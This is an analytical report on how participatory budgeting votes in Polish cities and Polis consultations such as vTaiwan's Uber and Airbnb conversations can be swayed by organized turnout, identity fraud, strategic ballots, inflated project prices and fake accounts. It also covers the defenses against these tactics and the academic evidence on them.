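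Results in other cities also suggest organized support. In Gdynia's 2020 vote, 10,958 people backed a new engine for a volunteer fire brigade, priced at 1 million złoty, far more than backed any other project. Elbląg's 2025 winners included playgrounds at two primary schools, an outdoor gym for pupils at a third, and organ concerts at a parish church. This year the concerts came first among the small projects in their district, with 768 votes, according to portel.pl. Schools, parishes and fire brigades have members they can reach easily. They also tend to propose things that families and neighbors like, so we can't tell from a list of winners how much of the support came from a campaign.

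Schools have a further advantage where children can vote. Polskie Radio PiK's *Rozpoczyna się Bydgoski Budżet Obywatelski. Mieszkańcy po raz 14. wybiorą projekty* reports that parents in Bydgoszcz may vote on behalf of children of any age. Two parents with three children can therefore lawfully cast five ballots. A pensioners' club with as many households as a school would have far fewer votes.

### Votes in other people's names

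In October 2024, Elbląg's mayor annulled that year's vote and ordered the replacement vote described above. In a letter to a councillor, the city hall said it suspected people of using others' personal data to fill in ballots and of forging the forms on which parents agree to let a minor vote (Urząd Miejski w Elblągu, 2024). Some residents could not vote because someone else had already voted in their name. Officials had questioned 415 paper ballots, according to portel.pl's *Prokuratura chce stawiać zarzuty ws. budżetu obywatelskiego*. By then 11,364 people were in the system and another 1,728 paper ballots were waiting, so the questioned ballots were about 3% of the total, although the count turned up further irregularities.

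Security cameras at city hall had filmed one person putting a large number of ballots in the box, and a handwriting expert compared the signatures with samples from the supposed voters. In July 2026, prosecutors were planning to bring charges.

The online fraud in Bydgoszcz was much bigger and left far less evidence. Officials there became suspicious of more than 14,000 votes for projects involving historic buses in the 2024 round. Residents had cast 49,040 votes in total in the 2021 round, according to Nasze Miasto's *Wiemy, jakie projekty wygrały Bydgoski Budżet Obywatelski 2021*. A rally of historic buses was one of the winners that year, so the cause had real supporters. A prosecutor said in Polskie Radio PiK's *Głosowanie przy pomocy m.in. fikcyjnych danych. Śledztwo w sprawie BBO 2024 trwa* that the culprits had reused the same people's data or invented people, and had used a VPN to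 hide their IP addresses.

Investigators asked for help from Cyprus, Romania, Latvia and Saint Vincent, among others, and were mostly told that nobody could identify the users. Polskie Radio PiK's *Śledczych pokonały serwery. Koniec dochodzenia w sprawie Bydgoskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego* reports that the investigation ended with a case against only one man, who had cast two votes using other people's data. Prosecutors asked the court to conditionally discontinue that case.

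In Gliwice, the fraud appears to have been unnecessary. Staff noticed unusual interest in a 21,000-złoty project for yoga classes for people over 40. They threw out 680 online votes and informed prosecutors, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Komuś bardzo zależało na zajęciach jogi. Głosowanie w GBO zgłoszone do prokuratury*. The project still won with its 42 valid votes.

Irregular votes changed a result in Gdynia, possibly without any fraud. wnp.pl's *Gdynia* reports that a wrongly configured program let residents vote more than once in the 2020 round, and 365 did. Some of them may have thought that they were allowed to vote again. When officials removed the second votes, a gymnastics class overtook theater and board games at a library. In another district, two projects that had received different numbers of votes became tied. The city funded both the original and the corrected winners, and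 the software company paid almost 20,000 złoty for the two extra projects.

It's hard to say how common this kind of fraud is. Elbląg's city hall wrote that it had found isolated cases of stolen identities in earlier rounds and routinely reported them to the police, but had never seen anything on the scale of 2024. Gliwice checks its votes every year and had not seen such a case before. Gelauff and Goel mention a public library of data from more than 800 participatory budgeting votes, mostly Polish, and a handful of large frauds seems small by comparison. But officials caught the Gliwice votes because 680 was implausibly high for a yoga class, and thirty false votes for a popular project near the cutoff might have passed unnoticed.

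Lawful campaigns are surely far more common than fraud, but they are less well documented because activities such as a parents' association sending emails don't lead to police reports. They make the news when they win a great deal of money, as in Kraków. None of these cases includes an allegation that voters themselves were paid. The advertisement for the gliders offered money to the people collecting the votes.

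### Defenses and what they cost

Most cities try to stop residents from voting more than once. In Poland the obvious tool is the PESEL, the national identification number. However, when NIK, the supreme audit office, examined one city's budget votes from 2016 to 2018, it found that requiring the number broke the data protection law of the time. NIK also objected to the city's minimum voting age of 16. Removing an age limit lets more people take part, but the city then has to accept ballots that adults fill in for children. Elbląg's forged consent forms were an abuse of this arrangement.

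Personal data are a weak check on identity because an impostor can know them too. Radio Kielce reported that residents of Kielce called city hall to say they couldn't vote because someone had already voted in their name. The system refused second votes as designed, but this shut out the real residents. A text-message check would at least not rely on personal data alone.

Voting in person is harder to fake on a large scale, but few residents seem to want it. In Toruń's vote on its 2024 budget, 97.5% of voters voted online and 2.5% on paper, according to the city's website (torun.pl). Many of the online voters would presumably go to a polling station if they had to, but turnout is already too low for a city to risk losing many of them. Bydgoszcz keeps online voting and adds staffed points in two shopping centers, which helps people without a computer but doesn't prevent online fraud by someone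 using a VPN.

Paper ballots alone are no safeguard either. The suspect ballots in Elbląg were on paper, and so were the ballots collected in bulk in Kraków. Paper is safer only if voters have to appear in person and prove their identity. Paper ballots also leave evidence. Prosecutors in Elbląg had video and handwriting, while those in Bydgoszcz had a list of foreign servers.

After the football dispute, Kraków changed how it accepts paper votes. Sęk had said he wanted officials to stamp the ballots so that nobody could print a stack at home. The city also set minimum hours of free public access to whatever the budget pays for, and restricted commercial rentals and exclusive club bookings during those hours. Clubs can still campaign, but winning is less valuable to a club that wants a field for itself. Łukasz Puła, an activist who has proposed many projects, told Rzeczpospolita that the experience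 had discouraged people and that there were fewer projects this year. Residents still had 440 to choose from. The changes applied to the whole city at once and followed months of bad publicity, so it's unclear whether the new rules or the publicity discouraged people.

District limits cap what a campaign can win in a single district, however many voters it brings out. Lublin, for example, gives each of its 27 districts 450,000 złoty for infrastructure and 50,000 for culture. Toruń lets each resident cast up to three votes in one local pool of their choice and three more for citywide projects (Polskie Radio PiK, *Mieszkańcy mają głos. Jesienią głosowanie na projekty Budżetu Obywatelskiego w Toruniu*, 2026). But smaller pools attract fewer voters, so it takes fewer people to win one. Elbląg's playground with 46 votes, for example, was a district project. District limits also do little against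 a series of similar projects entered in many places at once.

A city could also require everyone to choose a minimum number of projects. If the minimum were three, 300 parents voting for a school playground would have to give 600 votes to other projects, which might help a rival project beat the playground. They could avoid this by picking projects with no chance of winning. People who care about only one project would have to vote for others they know nothing about, or not vote at all.

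Annulling a vote is the bluntest defense, and Elbląg's figures suggest how much it can reduce turnout. In 2023, 9,438 people voted. The annulled round had reached 11,364, possibly including some of the forgeries, when the city closed the system, and the repeat drew 6,864. Some voters probably didn't realize they had to vote again, and others may have lost patience or trust. Gdańsk's turnout fell by almost a fifth this year without an annulment, so the scandal may not explain all of Elbląg's drop. If trust was the problem, it seems to have recovered, because more people voted in Elbląg this year than in 2023.

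## Strategic ballots and inflated project costs in participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, some voters can get a better outcome by considering how the city counts votes when they fill out their ballots. Proposers also have to decide what price to set, because a project's price affects both its chance of winning and how much money is left for other projects. The best ballot and the best price both depend on the counting rule.

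### Greedy approval and Equal Shares

Nearly all cities use some form of greedy approval. This rule, which Elbląg uses, funds projects in order of votes and skips any that no longer fit the budget. A single popular project can therefore use up the whole budget, even if almost half of the voters wanted something else.

The Method of Equal Shares limits what each group of voters can spend. As described in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023), the method first divides the budget into equal virtual shares, one per voter. It then finds the projects whose supporters can jointly pay the full cost from what they have left, and funds the one with the lowest cost per supporter. Supporters split the cost equally, but if one has too little left, she pays what she has and the others cover the difference. The process repeats until there are no more projects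 that their supporters can afford.

*Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2024) reports that several cities have used a variant that assumes a project costing twice as much does its supporters twice as much good. Price then cancels out, and the program starts with the affordable project that has the most supporters, as long as they can all pay an equal share.

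Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six want a sports field that costs 100, and four want a garden that costs 40. Greedy approval funds the field and nothing else. Under Equal Shares each voter holds 10, so the field's supporters have only 60 between them and can't buy it, while the garden's supporters have exactly enough. The city builds the garden and leaves 60 unspent.

### Hiding support for a popular project

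Equal Shares charges supporters for the projects they approve, so voters have a reason to free-ride by letting others pay for something they also want. Suppose ten voters again hold 10 each. Nine of them approve a park that costs 45, and only one of those nine wants a bicycle rack that costs 10.

If she approves both, the program funds the park first, because it costs 5 per supporter and the rack costs 10. She pays 5 and can't afford the rack with the 5 she has left. If she hides her support for the park, the other eight pay 5.625 each, which is 0.625 more than before. She then spends her full 10 on the rack, so the city funds both.

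To do this safely, she has to know that at least five other people will approve the park, since four would hold only 40. She also has to know what else they want. Suppose the other eight also want a fountain that costs 40. With her help they can pay for both, at 5 each for the park and 5 each for the fountain. Without her they hold only 80, and the two projects cost 85. The fountain is now cheaper per supporter, so the program funds it first and the park fails, leaving her with only the bicycle rack.

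Other voters may have the same idea. If each of the park's nine supporters wants a different 10-unit project, four of them can hide their support and the other five can still pay for the park. If a fifth hides theirs too, the remaining four can't afford it. Voters don't see each other's ballots before the count, so they have to use surveys or earlier results to guess how others will vote. That guess is fairly safe for a park that nine in ten people want, but most projects have much less support.

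The example also depends on the city leaving money unspent. With honest ballots the program stops after spending 45 of the 100, and many versions of the rule add a completion step to use the remainder. Faliszewski and colleagues use one based on the Phragmén rule, in which every voter receives more money at the same steady rate. A project's supporters buy it as soon as they have enough between them, if it fits the remaining budget. The honest voter soon has the 5 more she needs for her rack, so she gets both projects without lying.

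A different completion step can leave the incentive in place. Suppose the city spends the leftover money by greedy approval, and three of the other park supporters want a mural that costs 50. If everyone votes honestly, 55 remains after the park. The city then funds the mural, which has three votes to the rack's one, and can't afford the rack. If our voter hides her support for the park, the main count funds the rack, and the remaining 45 is too little for the mural.

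### Filling up the ballot

Strategic voting is hard to detect because real ballots record what people chose, not what they wanted. Warsaw is a useful case because it changed its ballot format. In 2018 and 2019, residents used knapsack ballots, which cap the total cost of a voter's choices. In 2020 and 2021, they could approve up to 15 projects in their district, regardless of cost. The city counted votes by greedy approval under both formats.

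Szczupska (2025), in *Cost Considerations in Participatory Budgeting*, found that the average ballot grew from about six projects to nine in 2020 and ten in 2021. The average price of a chosen project rose from roughly 143,000 złoty to 210,000 and then 233,000. With both knapsack and approval ballots, voters tended to use most or all of what the ballot allowed. Nearly half of the knapsack ballots spent more than 80% of the budget, and almost half of the voters in 2021 used all 15 approvals.

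Szczupska cites an official evaluation in which many knapsack voters said they had picked one project they cared about and then added cheap ones to use up the money. She calls this strategic, but it can backfire, as another evaluation had warned. Suppose the budget is 100 and a playground costs 60. It has 41 votes, while three murals at 20 each have 45, 40 and 40. The playground comes second and is funded. If two of its supporters each spend their remaining 40 on the two less popular murals, those murals rise to 42 votes. The city then funds all three murals and has only 40 left, too little for the playground.

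A strategic voter would have left the rest of her ballot blank. Voters who added cheap projects may have liked them a little, which would make their ballots sincere. Others may have ticked murals without much thought because the screen showed they had money left. We can't tell these voters apart from the Warsaw ballots alone. The evaluations report voters' stated reasons, which are useful but second-hand evidence.

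Larger budgets are another possible reason for the higher prices, besides the change of ballot. Warsaw also abolished its votes for parts of districts, cutting the number of separate votes from 90 to 19, and proposers responded to the larger budgets with more expensive projects. Szczupska therefore measured each price as a share of the budget in its own vote. Under the knapsack ballot, expensive projects were about as popular as cheap ones, with rank correlations between price and popularity of -0.13 and -0.02. Under the approval ballot, expensive projects were more popular than cheap ones, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.36. This adjustment still leaves some doubt, because a new bench competes well when only its neighbors vote, but not when a whole district votes and the alternative is a large park.

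To isolate the effect of the ballot format, Szczupska had 180 Warsaw residents vote in a fictional election with 50 real projects and a budget of 10 million złoty. They voted once with a knapsack ballot and once by approving up to ten projects, in random order. The projects they approved cost about a third more on average than those they chose on the knapsack ballot. Greedy approval would have funded ten projects from the approval ballots and 21 from the knapsack ballots, with nine in common. Few participants can have been clicking at random, because only 1.9% chose entirely different projects the second time. But nothing was at stake and Szczupska didn't know what participants preferred, so the experiment can't separate strategic ballots from sincere ones.

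### Cost differences without any strategy

Gelauff and Goel collected paired ballots from real elections. In 17 of these elections, the projects on a voter's approval ballot cost more on average than those on the same voter's knapsack ballot, by about 4% of the total budget. For each voter's most expensive choice, the average difference was only 0.4%, and its direction varied between elections. Voters seem to have kept similar favorites on both ballots and changed the cheaper projects.

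Gelauff and Goel then showed that such a difference can appear without strategic voting. They took ranked ballots from 31 elections and worked out how each voter would have filled in approval and knapsack ballots by following her own ranking. On the approval ballot she would choose her top four projects, and on the knapsack ballot she would go down her list and add every project that fit the remaining budget. In 23 elections, voters whose approval list had the higher average cost outnumbered those whose knapsack list did. The reverse was true in two. A voter who has used most of her knapsack budget has room only for cheap projects.

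Gelauff and Goel's data allow a decent check for carelessness. In most elections, the typical voter's first ballot overlapped with her own second ballot at least as much as with anyone else's second ballot, which would be very unlikely if people were clicking at random. Strategic voting is harder to detect. A voter who misreports her preferences on the official ballot has no reason to do so on one that won't count, so differences between the two might reveal strategy. But the two ballots also had different formats, which could explain the differences instead. Gelauff and Goel suggest asking real voters whether they know the counting method and take it into account.

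Fairstein and colleagues looked for carelessness more directly. They recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to vote in a hypothetical city. Each participant saw one of four lists of projects, voted using one of six ballot formats, and then answered questions about their ballot. On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each group passed this check. The others may have answered at random, lost interest or misunderstood the format. Passing earned a bonus of 75%, but the election results didn't affect anyone's pay. Participants therefore had a reason to pay attention but no reason to vote strategically. The researchers couldn't have recognized a strategic ballot anyway, because they didn't know anyone's true preferences.

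The same ballots provide some evidence about the counting rules. Fairstein and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 voters from each group and counted only their ballots. Equal Shares funded nearly the same projects in every draw and under every ballot format, while the results of greedy approval often changed. An organizer would therefore have had little success manipulating Equal Shares through the choice of ballot format. The draws were random, so they don't show how either rule would respond to a get-out-the-vote campaign for one project. They don't test free-riding either, because nobody in the study had a reason to hide support for a project.

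### A laboratory test with known preferences

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) solved the problem of unknown preferences by assigning each participant a target division of the budget. The 120 participants, mainly students in Karlsruhe, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units among three projects. Each participant earned more, up to €2 a round, the closer the group's result came to her target. The researchers could therefore tell exactly when a participant's vote differed from her target, and whether the difference could have helped her.

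Half of the groups used the mean of the five proposals. In one set of targets, the five members wanted the third project to get 60, 25, 82, 20 and 85, so honest votes would give it 54.4. If the member who wants 82 asks for 100, the mean rises to 58. Participants soon understood this, and only about 6% of all votes under the mean were honest. When participants knew only their own targets, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding a role in which honesty was the best strategy. More than a third of votes exactly matched the extreme strategy that theory predicts.

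The other groups used a normalized median, which takes the median proposal for each project and then scales the three medians up or down so that they add up to 100. A voter who is above the median for a project can't raise that median by asking for more, but the scaling means the rule can still be manipulated somewhat. With the same targets as before, the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The member who wants 20, 20 and 60 can get that by proposing 35, 35 and 30, because the medians then become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to 20, 20 and 60.

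None of the participants who could have profited from such a lie found it. Yet only 19% of votes under the median rule were honest, although honesty was a sensible strategy for almost everyone. If the rest of the group had been honest, about 60% of votes would have been as good for the voter as any alternative, so many of the false votes neither helped nor hurt the people who cast them. Some participants said that in the rounds without full information they had been trying to irritate the others. Knowing people's preferences can therefore reveal which votes are false, but not every false vote is strategic.

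The groups still did better under the median. When everyone knew all five targets, 89% of the results under the median were efficient, meaning nobody could have gained without somebody else losing, compared with 65% under the mean.

This is the clearest evidence here that people misreport their preferences when doing so benefits them and the method is easy to see. Misreporting is harder to learn in city votes. Projects are usually all-or-nothing, one ballot among thousands rarely changes the result, and voters wait a year for the next vote, while the students got immediate feedback. Free-riding under Equal Shares is also more like the complicated lie the students missed than the simple one of asking for 100 instead of 82.

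### How much to ask for

Proposers have more influence over the result than a single voter because they can change the size of a project. A cycling group could ask for new paint on a few bike paths, for one new path, or for a whole network. Faliszewski and colleagues model this choice as a game. Each project has a minimum cost of delivery and a proposer who sets its price. The proposer's payoff is the price minus the minimum cost if the project wins, and zero otherwise. She spends the difference on the project rather than keeping it, and the model assumes that more money buys a better project and that she always wants a better one.

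Faliszewski and colleagues also assume that proposers know all the votes in advance and that prices don't affect how people vote. They then look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of prices where no proposer could do better by changing only her own. A later version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

In this example, 20 voters decide how to spend a budget of 100, and projects have no minimum costs. Twelve voters approve a cycle path, nine approve new trees and four approve a seniors' club. Five voters approve both the path and the trees, and everyone else approves one project. The table shows the equilibrium prices of winning projects under greedy approval, a rule that ranks projects by votes per unit of cost, and the variant of Equal Shares that several cities have used.

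| Counting rule | Cycle path (12 votes) | Trees (9 votes) | Seniors' club (4 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy approval | 100 | Not funded | Not funded |
| Votes per unit of cost | 48 | 36 | 16 |
| Equal Shares, city variant | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Greedy approval funds the cycle path first whatever it costs, so its proposer asks for the whole budget. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the proposer of the most popular project does this in every equilibrium. Ranking projects by votes per unit of cost penalizes higher requests. If the path's proposer raises her request from 48 to 50, the path drops to last place. The other two projects are then funded first for a total of 52, leaving 48, which is too little for the path.

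Under Equal Shares each voter holds 5, so the path's twelve supporters can pay at most 60, and its proposer asks for all 60. Five of the nine people who want trees also supported the path, so they have nothing left. The other four can pay only 20, the same as the four supporters of the seniors' club. A project does well under this variant if its supporters don't also approve something more popular.

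When projects have minimum costs, ranking by votes per unit of cost may not lead to stable prices. Suppose the budget is 10 and two projects have five supporters each. One costs at least 6 and wins ties, while the other has no minimum. The proposer of the second project wants to charge just under 6, but she has no best price because she can always go slightly closer to 6. If prices had to be whole units, she would charge 5. Faliszewski and colleagues also found small elections with no equilibrium under the Phragmén rule and under the version of Equal Shares that starts with the lowest cost per supporter. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, whatever the minimum costs, only for the variant in the table. The equilibrium prices for that variant take account of how supporters overlap.

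### Incentives in real elections

Faliszewski and colleagues applied the model to ballots from real votes, including one in the Warsaw district of Wesoła in 2022 and one in the Kleine Wereld area of Amsterdam in 2019. The Amsterdam vote had 52 projects, 426 voters and a budget of €250,000. For each project, the researchers calculated the highest price at which it would have won if the ballots and all other prices had stayed the same. Under greedy approval, which both places had used, the most popular projects could have cost far more and still won. Most of the others couldn't have won at any realistic price.

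The researchers then let simulated proposers adjust their prices over 10,000 steps. At each step, one randomly chosen proposer lowered her price by up to 10% if her project was losing, or raised it by up to 10% if it would still win. Under greedy approval, the project with the most votes took the entire budget. Ranking by votes per unit of cost made prices proportional to support. The city variant of Equal Shares, which includes a completion step, funded fewer and more expensive projects than the other proportional rules. The researchers consider this an advantage because cities struggle to manage many small projects at once.

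The same calculation applies to Elbląg's 2025 budget, assuming the votes had stayed the same. The proposers of the first-placed speech therapy project could have asked for the whole 1.1 million złoty instead of 330,000, leaving nothing for anyone else. The workshops and concerts in second place could have cost 770,000 instead of 100,000. Neither group asked for anything close to the optimal price in the model.

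Several things may explain this restraint. Proposers set their prices before anyone has voted, and a group that asks for the whole budget and comes second may get nothing. Elbląg's sidewalk, priced at exactly 1.1 million złoty, failed this way. Cities also commonly have experts review proposals and estimate their costs before the vote, so proposers aren't free to choose any figure. Some proposers presumably just want to fund a project such as speech therapy for local children, without taking money from another such as a music festival.

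A high price might also put voters off, contrary to the model's assumption. This should matter more with a knapsack ballot, where choosing an expensive project leaves less of the budget for others. In Warsaw, expensive projects were clearly more popular than cheaper ones under the approval ballot, but not under the knapsack ballot. But Gelauff and Goel found that the ballot format had little consistent effect on the price of each voter's most expensive choice. Knapsack ballots may therefore do little to restrain the prices of popular projects, whose proposers have the most to gain from raising them.

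In these calculations, Faliszewski and colleagues work out what proposers would gain by raising their prices, but they do not observe padding and have no data on why anyone chose a particular price. They come closest when they remark that some cities have projects of the form "improvement of infrastructure in areas X, Y, and Z", which suggests that proposers are bundling small projects to gain votes. Proposers may also bundle projects for innocent reasons, for example because a contractor charges less to do three jobs together than separately.

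A price equal to the whole budget, like that of Elbląg's sidewalk, is just as ambiguous. The proposers may have inflated the cost to reach the limit, or shortened the sidewalk to stay within it. To tell which, an auditor would need the original plans and independent quotes for the same work. Final bills alone wouldn't be enough, because a group that asked for more than it needed could spend the extra money on better paving.

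## Organized participation in Polis conversations

In participatory budgeting, 300 extra supporters add 300 votes to a project's total. Polis instead identifies statements that every opinion group supports, so a company can fill a conversation with its own supporters and still not get its demands listed as points of agreement.

### From votes to a consensus score

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software maps participants based on their votes. The software records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using 1 for agreement, -1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass. Most people see only some of the statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, so a supporter who follows a link, endorses one statement and leaves doesn't appear on the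 map.

If a conversation has 100 statements, each participant's votes can be plotted as a point in 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants differ most, and Polis uses these as the axes of a two-dimensional map. In a 2015 conversation about Uber in Taiwan, the two directions captured 28% of the variation in votes, so the map left out most of it.

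Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes toward the center of the map. To correct for this, the software divides the total number of statements by the number a person voted on, takes the square root, and multiplies the person's distance from the center by the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the center as before the correction. This helps busy participants, but it also lets a fake account take up a clear position with few votes.

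The software then runs k-means on the map with two, three, four and five groups. It chooses the number of groups that best separates people from neighboring groups, but changes the display only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. Since it never uses fewer than two groups, it divides participants even if their opinions form a continuous spectrum. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, acknowledges that there is no single right way to find the groups.

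The score for common ground, called group-informed consensus, multiplies the levels of agreement in all the groups:

score = P(group 1) × P(group 2) × ... × P(last group)

P = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group)

The votes here are all those on the statement, including passes. The added 1 and 2 set P to one half before anyone in a group has voted, and they make little difference after a few dozen votes.

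Suppose a conversation about home-sharing has two groups. In group A, 79 of 98 people agree that hosts should carry insurance, so P is 80/100, or 0.80. In group B, 34 of 48 agree, so P is 35/50, or 0.70. The score is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. A second statement, that the government should stay out of home-sharing, has 94 supporters in A but only nine in B. It scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, even though 71% of all participants agree with it.

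### What new arrivals can change

Now suppose a company persuades 300 supporters to join. They all want the government to stay out and oppose compulsory insurance, but they vote like group A on most other statements, so the software puts them in that group. The table compares this with a smaller operation in which 50 fake accounts join group B.

| Statement | Situation | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Score |
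|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts should carry insurance | Before | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Hosts should carry insurance | 300 supporters join A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Government should stay out | Before | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Government should stay out | 300 supporters join A | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Government should stay out | 50 fake accounts join B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The 300 supporters raise overall agreement with staying out from 71% to 90% but barely change its score, which can't exceed B's 0.20 however many more people join A. But they also turn group A against insurance, which removes it from the common ground, so a bloc can break a consensus even though it can't create one on its own.

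The newcomers could also change how the software groups everyone else. If they vote very differently from the others, the software may merge A and B, because A and B are closer to each other than to the newcomers. In the merged group, 103 of 146 people want the government to stay out, so P is 0.70. The newcomers' P is almost 1, so the statement now scores 0.70, even though nobody in B has changed their mind. If the software forms three groups instead, the score stays at 0.19.

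Running the 50 fake accounts takes more skill. They vote like members of B on everything except the one statement the attacker wants to promote, which ends up scoring slightly higher than the insurance statement did. One unusual vote among dozens hardly changes an account's place on the map. The attacker needs fewer accounts if the group is smaller. This tactic is called synthetic consensus, and it also threatens Community Notes. The attacker can see whom to imitate if the organizer shows the groups during voting, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* confirms that participants may see full or partial results while they take part.

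Newer versions of Polis also choose which statements to show more often. The formula favors statements that have wide agreement, draw few passes and strongly separate participants, and it gives new ones a large boost. Newness alone makes a statement with no votes 81 times as likely to appear as one with many votes. Somebody who submits dozens of statements can therefore take up a lot of other people's time, unless a moderator removes the statements.

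### Airbnb's email

vTaiwan is a consultation process that volunteer programmers built with the Taiwanese government. It uses Polis to collect opinions, which the organizers then take to a meeting of officials and interested parties. Audrey Tang, who moderated its conversations on Uber and Airbnb and later became Taiwan's digital minister, says that Airbnb emailed all its members in Taiwan and asked them to show their support on the platform. vTaiwan's conversations have attracted between 350 and 2,300 participants, as Tseng (2022) reports in *Algorithmic empowerment*, so even a weak response to a national mailing could have outnumbered everyone else.

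By Tang's account, people who had used Airbnb split into three groups rather than voting as a bloc. One wanted the service to comply with some laws, another wanted landlords to have duties, and the third wanted guarantees of quality, with Airbnb answerable for people who listed dozens of near-identical homes. Only a minority said the government should stay out.

This makes sense if the email reached mostly guests. Someone who likes renting rooms through Airbnb may still want them to be safe, and doesn't share the company's interest in avoiding costs. By contrast, members of a football club usually want the new field their club is campaigning for. Polis also asked people to vote on many separate statements, including ones about the duties of hosts, rather than on whether they supported Airbnb.

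In an interview, Tseng and Tang (2018) discuss a stricter version of the consensus score, which is zero unless more than half of every group agrees. Under that rule, if the members had followed the company's line and formed a group of Airbnb loyalists, they could have blocked every proposal for regulation by voting against it. Tang said the organizers could extend a conversation that failed to produce enough agreement, but more time wouldn't have helped against a determined group.

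The organizers also used their own judgment alongside the software's results. Tang considered people who had never used Airbnb at least as important as users, and combined four points from them with the three from users to form the agenda for the next stage. This limits what a company can gain by bringing in customers, but only if people are honest about whether they are customers, which Polis cannot check.

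According to Tang, Airbnb had also studied the Uber case and came with concessions, including an insurance program for Taiwan and an offer to report people who listed many identical homes. These may have helped it more than the email did. Neither the email nor the concessions secured lasting goodwill, and in April 2019 the Taipei Times (2019) reported that a ministry wanted to fine Airbnb and similar sites up to NT$2 million, about $65,000, for promoting the services of room-leasing operators. The company planned to protest.

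Tang's story is an organizer's recollection that reflects well on a platform Tang helped build, and some details are unreliable. In one account the email seems to go out when the conversation starts, while in the 2018 interview the "huge influx" comes two days before the end. Tang has also recalled "thousands of participants" in the Uber conversation, which had 1,737. The three groups consisted of people who had used Airbnb, some of whom may have joined earlier on their own rather than because of the email.

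Tang said in 2018 that the data from all of vTaiwan's Polis conversations were on GitHub, including each participant's group and votes. A researcher could use such records to check whether most Airbnb users did accept regulation. To learn what effect the email had, the researcher would also need to know when each participant joined or how they heard about the conversation.

Airbnb routinely asked its members for political support. *The Airbnb Movement* (Yates, 2021) describes clubs of selected hosts that the company organized in hundreds of towns and cities to campaign for favorable rules. Most of them rented out their own homes, and Yates considers them unrepresentative of Airbnb's landlords. If Airbnb had sent only these hosts to vTaiwan, it would probably have had a more loyal bloc than by writing to everyone.

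### The Uber conversation

The Uber conversation of 2015 is much better documented. Over a month, its participants cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. The organizers did a lot of the mobilizing themselves, inviting taxi drivers and Uber drivers and paying for Facebook posts to attract men and women from different regions. Small and colleagues report that 1,238 participants remained after the seven-vote rule and moderation.

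In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng followed the groups day by day with help from a Polis data scientist. The software found four groups on July 15, three on July 16 and two on July 17. Only 93 people joined in that time, according to Tseng, so a small number of new participants and their votes can change the groups early in a conversation. By the third day, the camp that wanted Uber regulated or suspended seemed to be the larger one, but the pro-Uber camp was larger by the end.

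A campaign by Uber would produce that shift, but so could the Facebook posts or customers telling their friends. Neither Moats and Tseng nor Small and colleagues document a campaign by either side. The developers found that participants were spread across Taiwan much like the population, which pleased Tang. That spread isn't evidence against organized turnout, though, because taxi drivers and Uber customers don't all live in one city.

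Some of the timestamps that Moats and Tseng print do suggest organized posting. On July 15, four statements critical of Uber appeared within 18 seconds. The next day, 11 statements appeared in less than 50 minutes, all attacking Uber or calling for tighter rules. Someone may have pasted in prepared texts. But the moderator also added statements and rewrote other people's, and Moats and Tseng think one of the 11 was probably the moderator's shorter version of an earlier complaint.

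According to one statement in the Polis conversation about Uber, the government should try to suspend the company's business and citizens didn't need to give their opinions. That statement ended with more disagree votes than any other in the conversation. Submitting a demand on Polis is easy, but it also lets opponents vote against it.

The moderator had more influence than any participant. After moderation, 98 of the nearly 200 statements remained. Small and colleagues write that the rejected ones were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and acknowledge that Polis depends on moderators who try to avoid bias. A worker who prepared the results for the face-to-face meeting told Tseng that they left out the opinions specific to one group. Tang, however, said that minority groups were represented. If officials see only the shared statements, a company gains less from enlarging its own group than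 from blocking an unwelcome statement or persuading the moderator to drop it.

### Is a large turnout gaming?

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* does not treat organized participation as a problem. It calls a large turnout from one camp "extremely valuable", because organizers may know less than they think about what these people want and how they compare with others. The Airbnb case supports this. If Tang remembers correctly, a campaign meant to show support for the company revealed that most of its customers wanted rules.

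The Project's argument is sound if organizers treat the result as a catalog of opinions, but not if they treat group sizes as shares of the public, which is an easy mistake to make. Tang described presenting a minority group with the words "only has 10 percent of population", but the software can only measure the group's share of participants. If a single email persuaded enough people from the other camp to join, that share could fall to 3% without anyone changing their mind.

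Small and colleagues write that turnout in the Uber conversation matched or exceeded that of traditional opinion polls, which invites the same confusion between size and representativeness. Polls also need random selection or careful weighting. A conversation with 1,238 volunteers can still be badly skewed, and adding another thousand from the same mailing list would make the skew worse.

The Project also claims that many ways of gaming Polis would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". It doesn't explain how, because it fears that doing so would speed up an arms race. Large organizations worried about gaming can ask it for advice on logins, cloud systems and later analysis of the data.

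The claim is believable for crude attacks. If 300 accounts arrived within an hour and voted identically, anyone who looked at the table would notice. The 50 accounts that imitate group B are harder to spot, because each differs from a typical member by one vote, and real people also hold the occasional unusual opinion. *Gaming Polis* names no attack that the Project has caught and gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't check the claim. The Project could publish how many attacks it has found without revealing its methods.

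Outside researchers can test part of the claim, because Polis is open source and *Data exports from "open data" Polis conversations* lists the Uber conversation among those with public data. They could add votes from 50 imitators to the real ones, rerun the grouping and ask a colleague to pick out the imitators.

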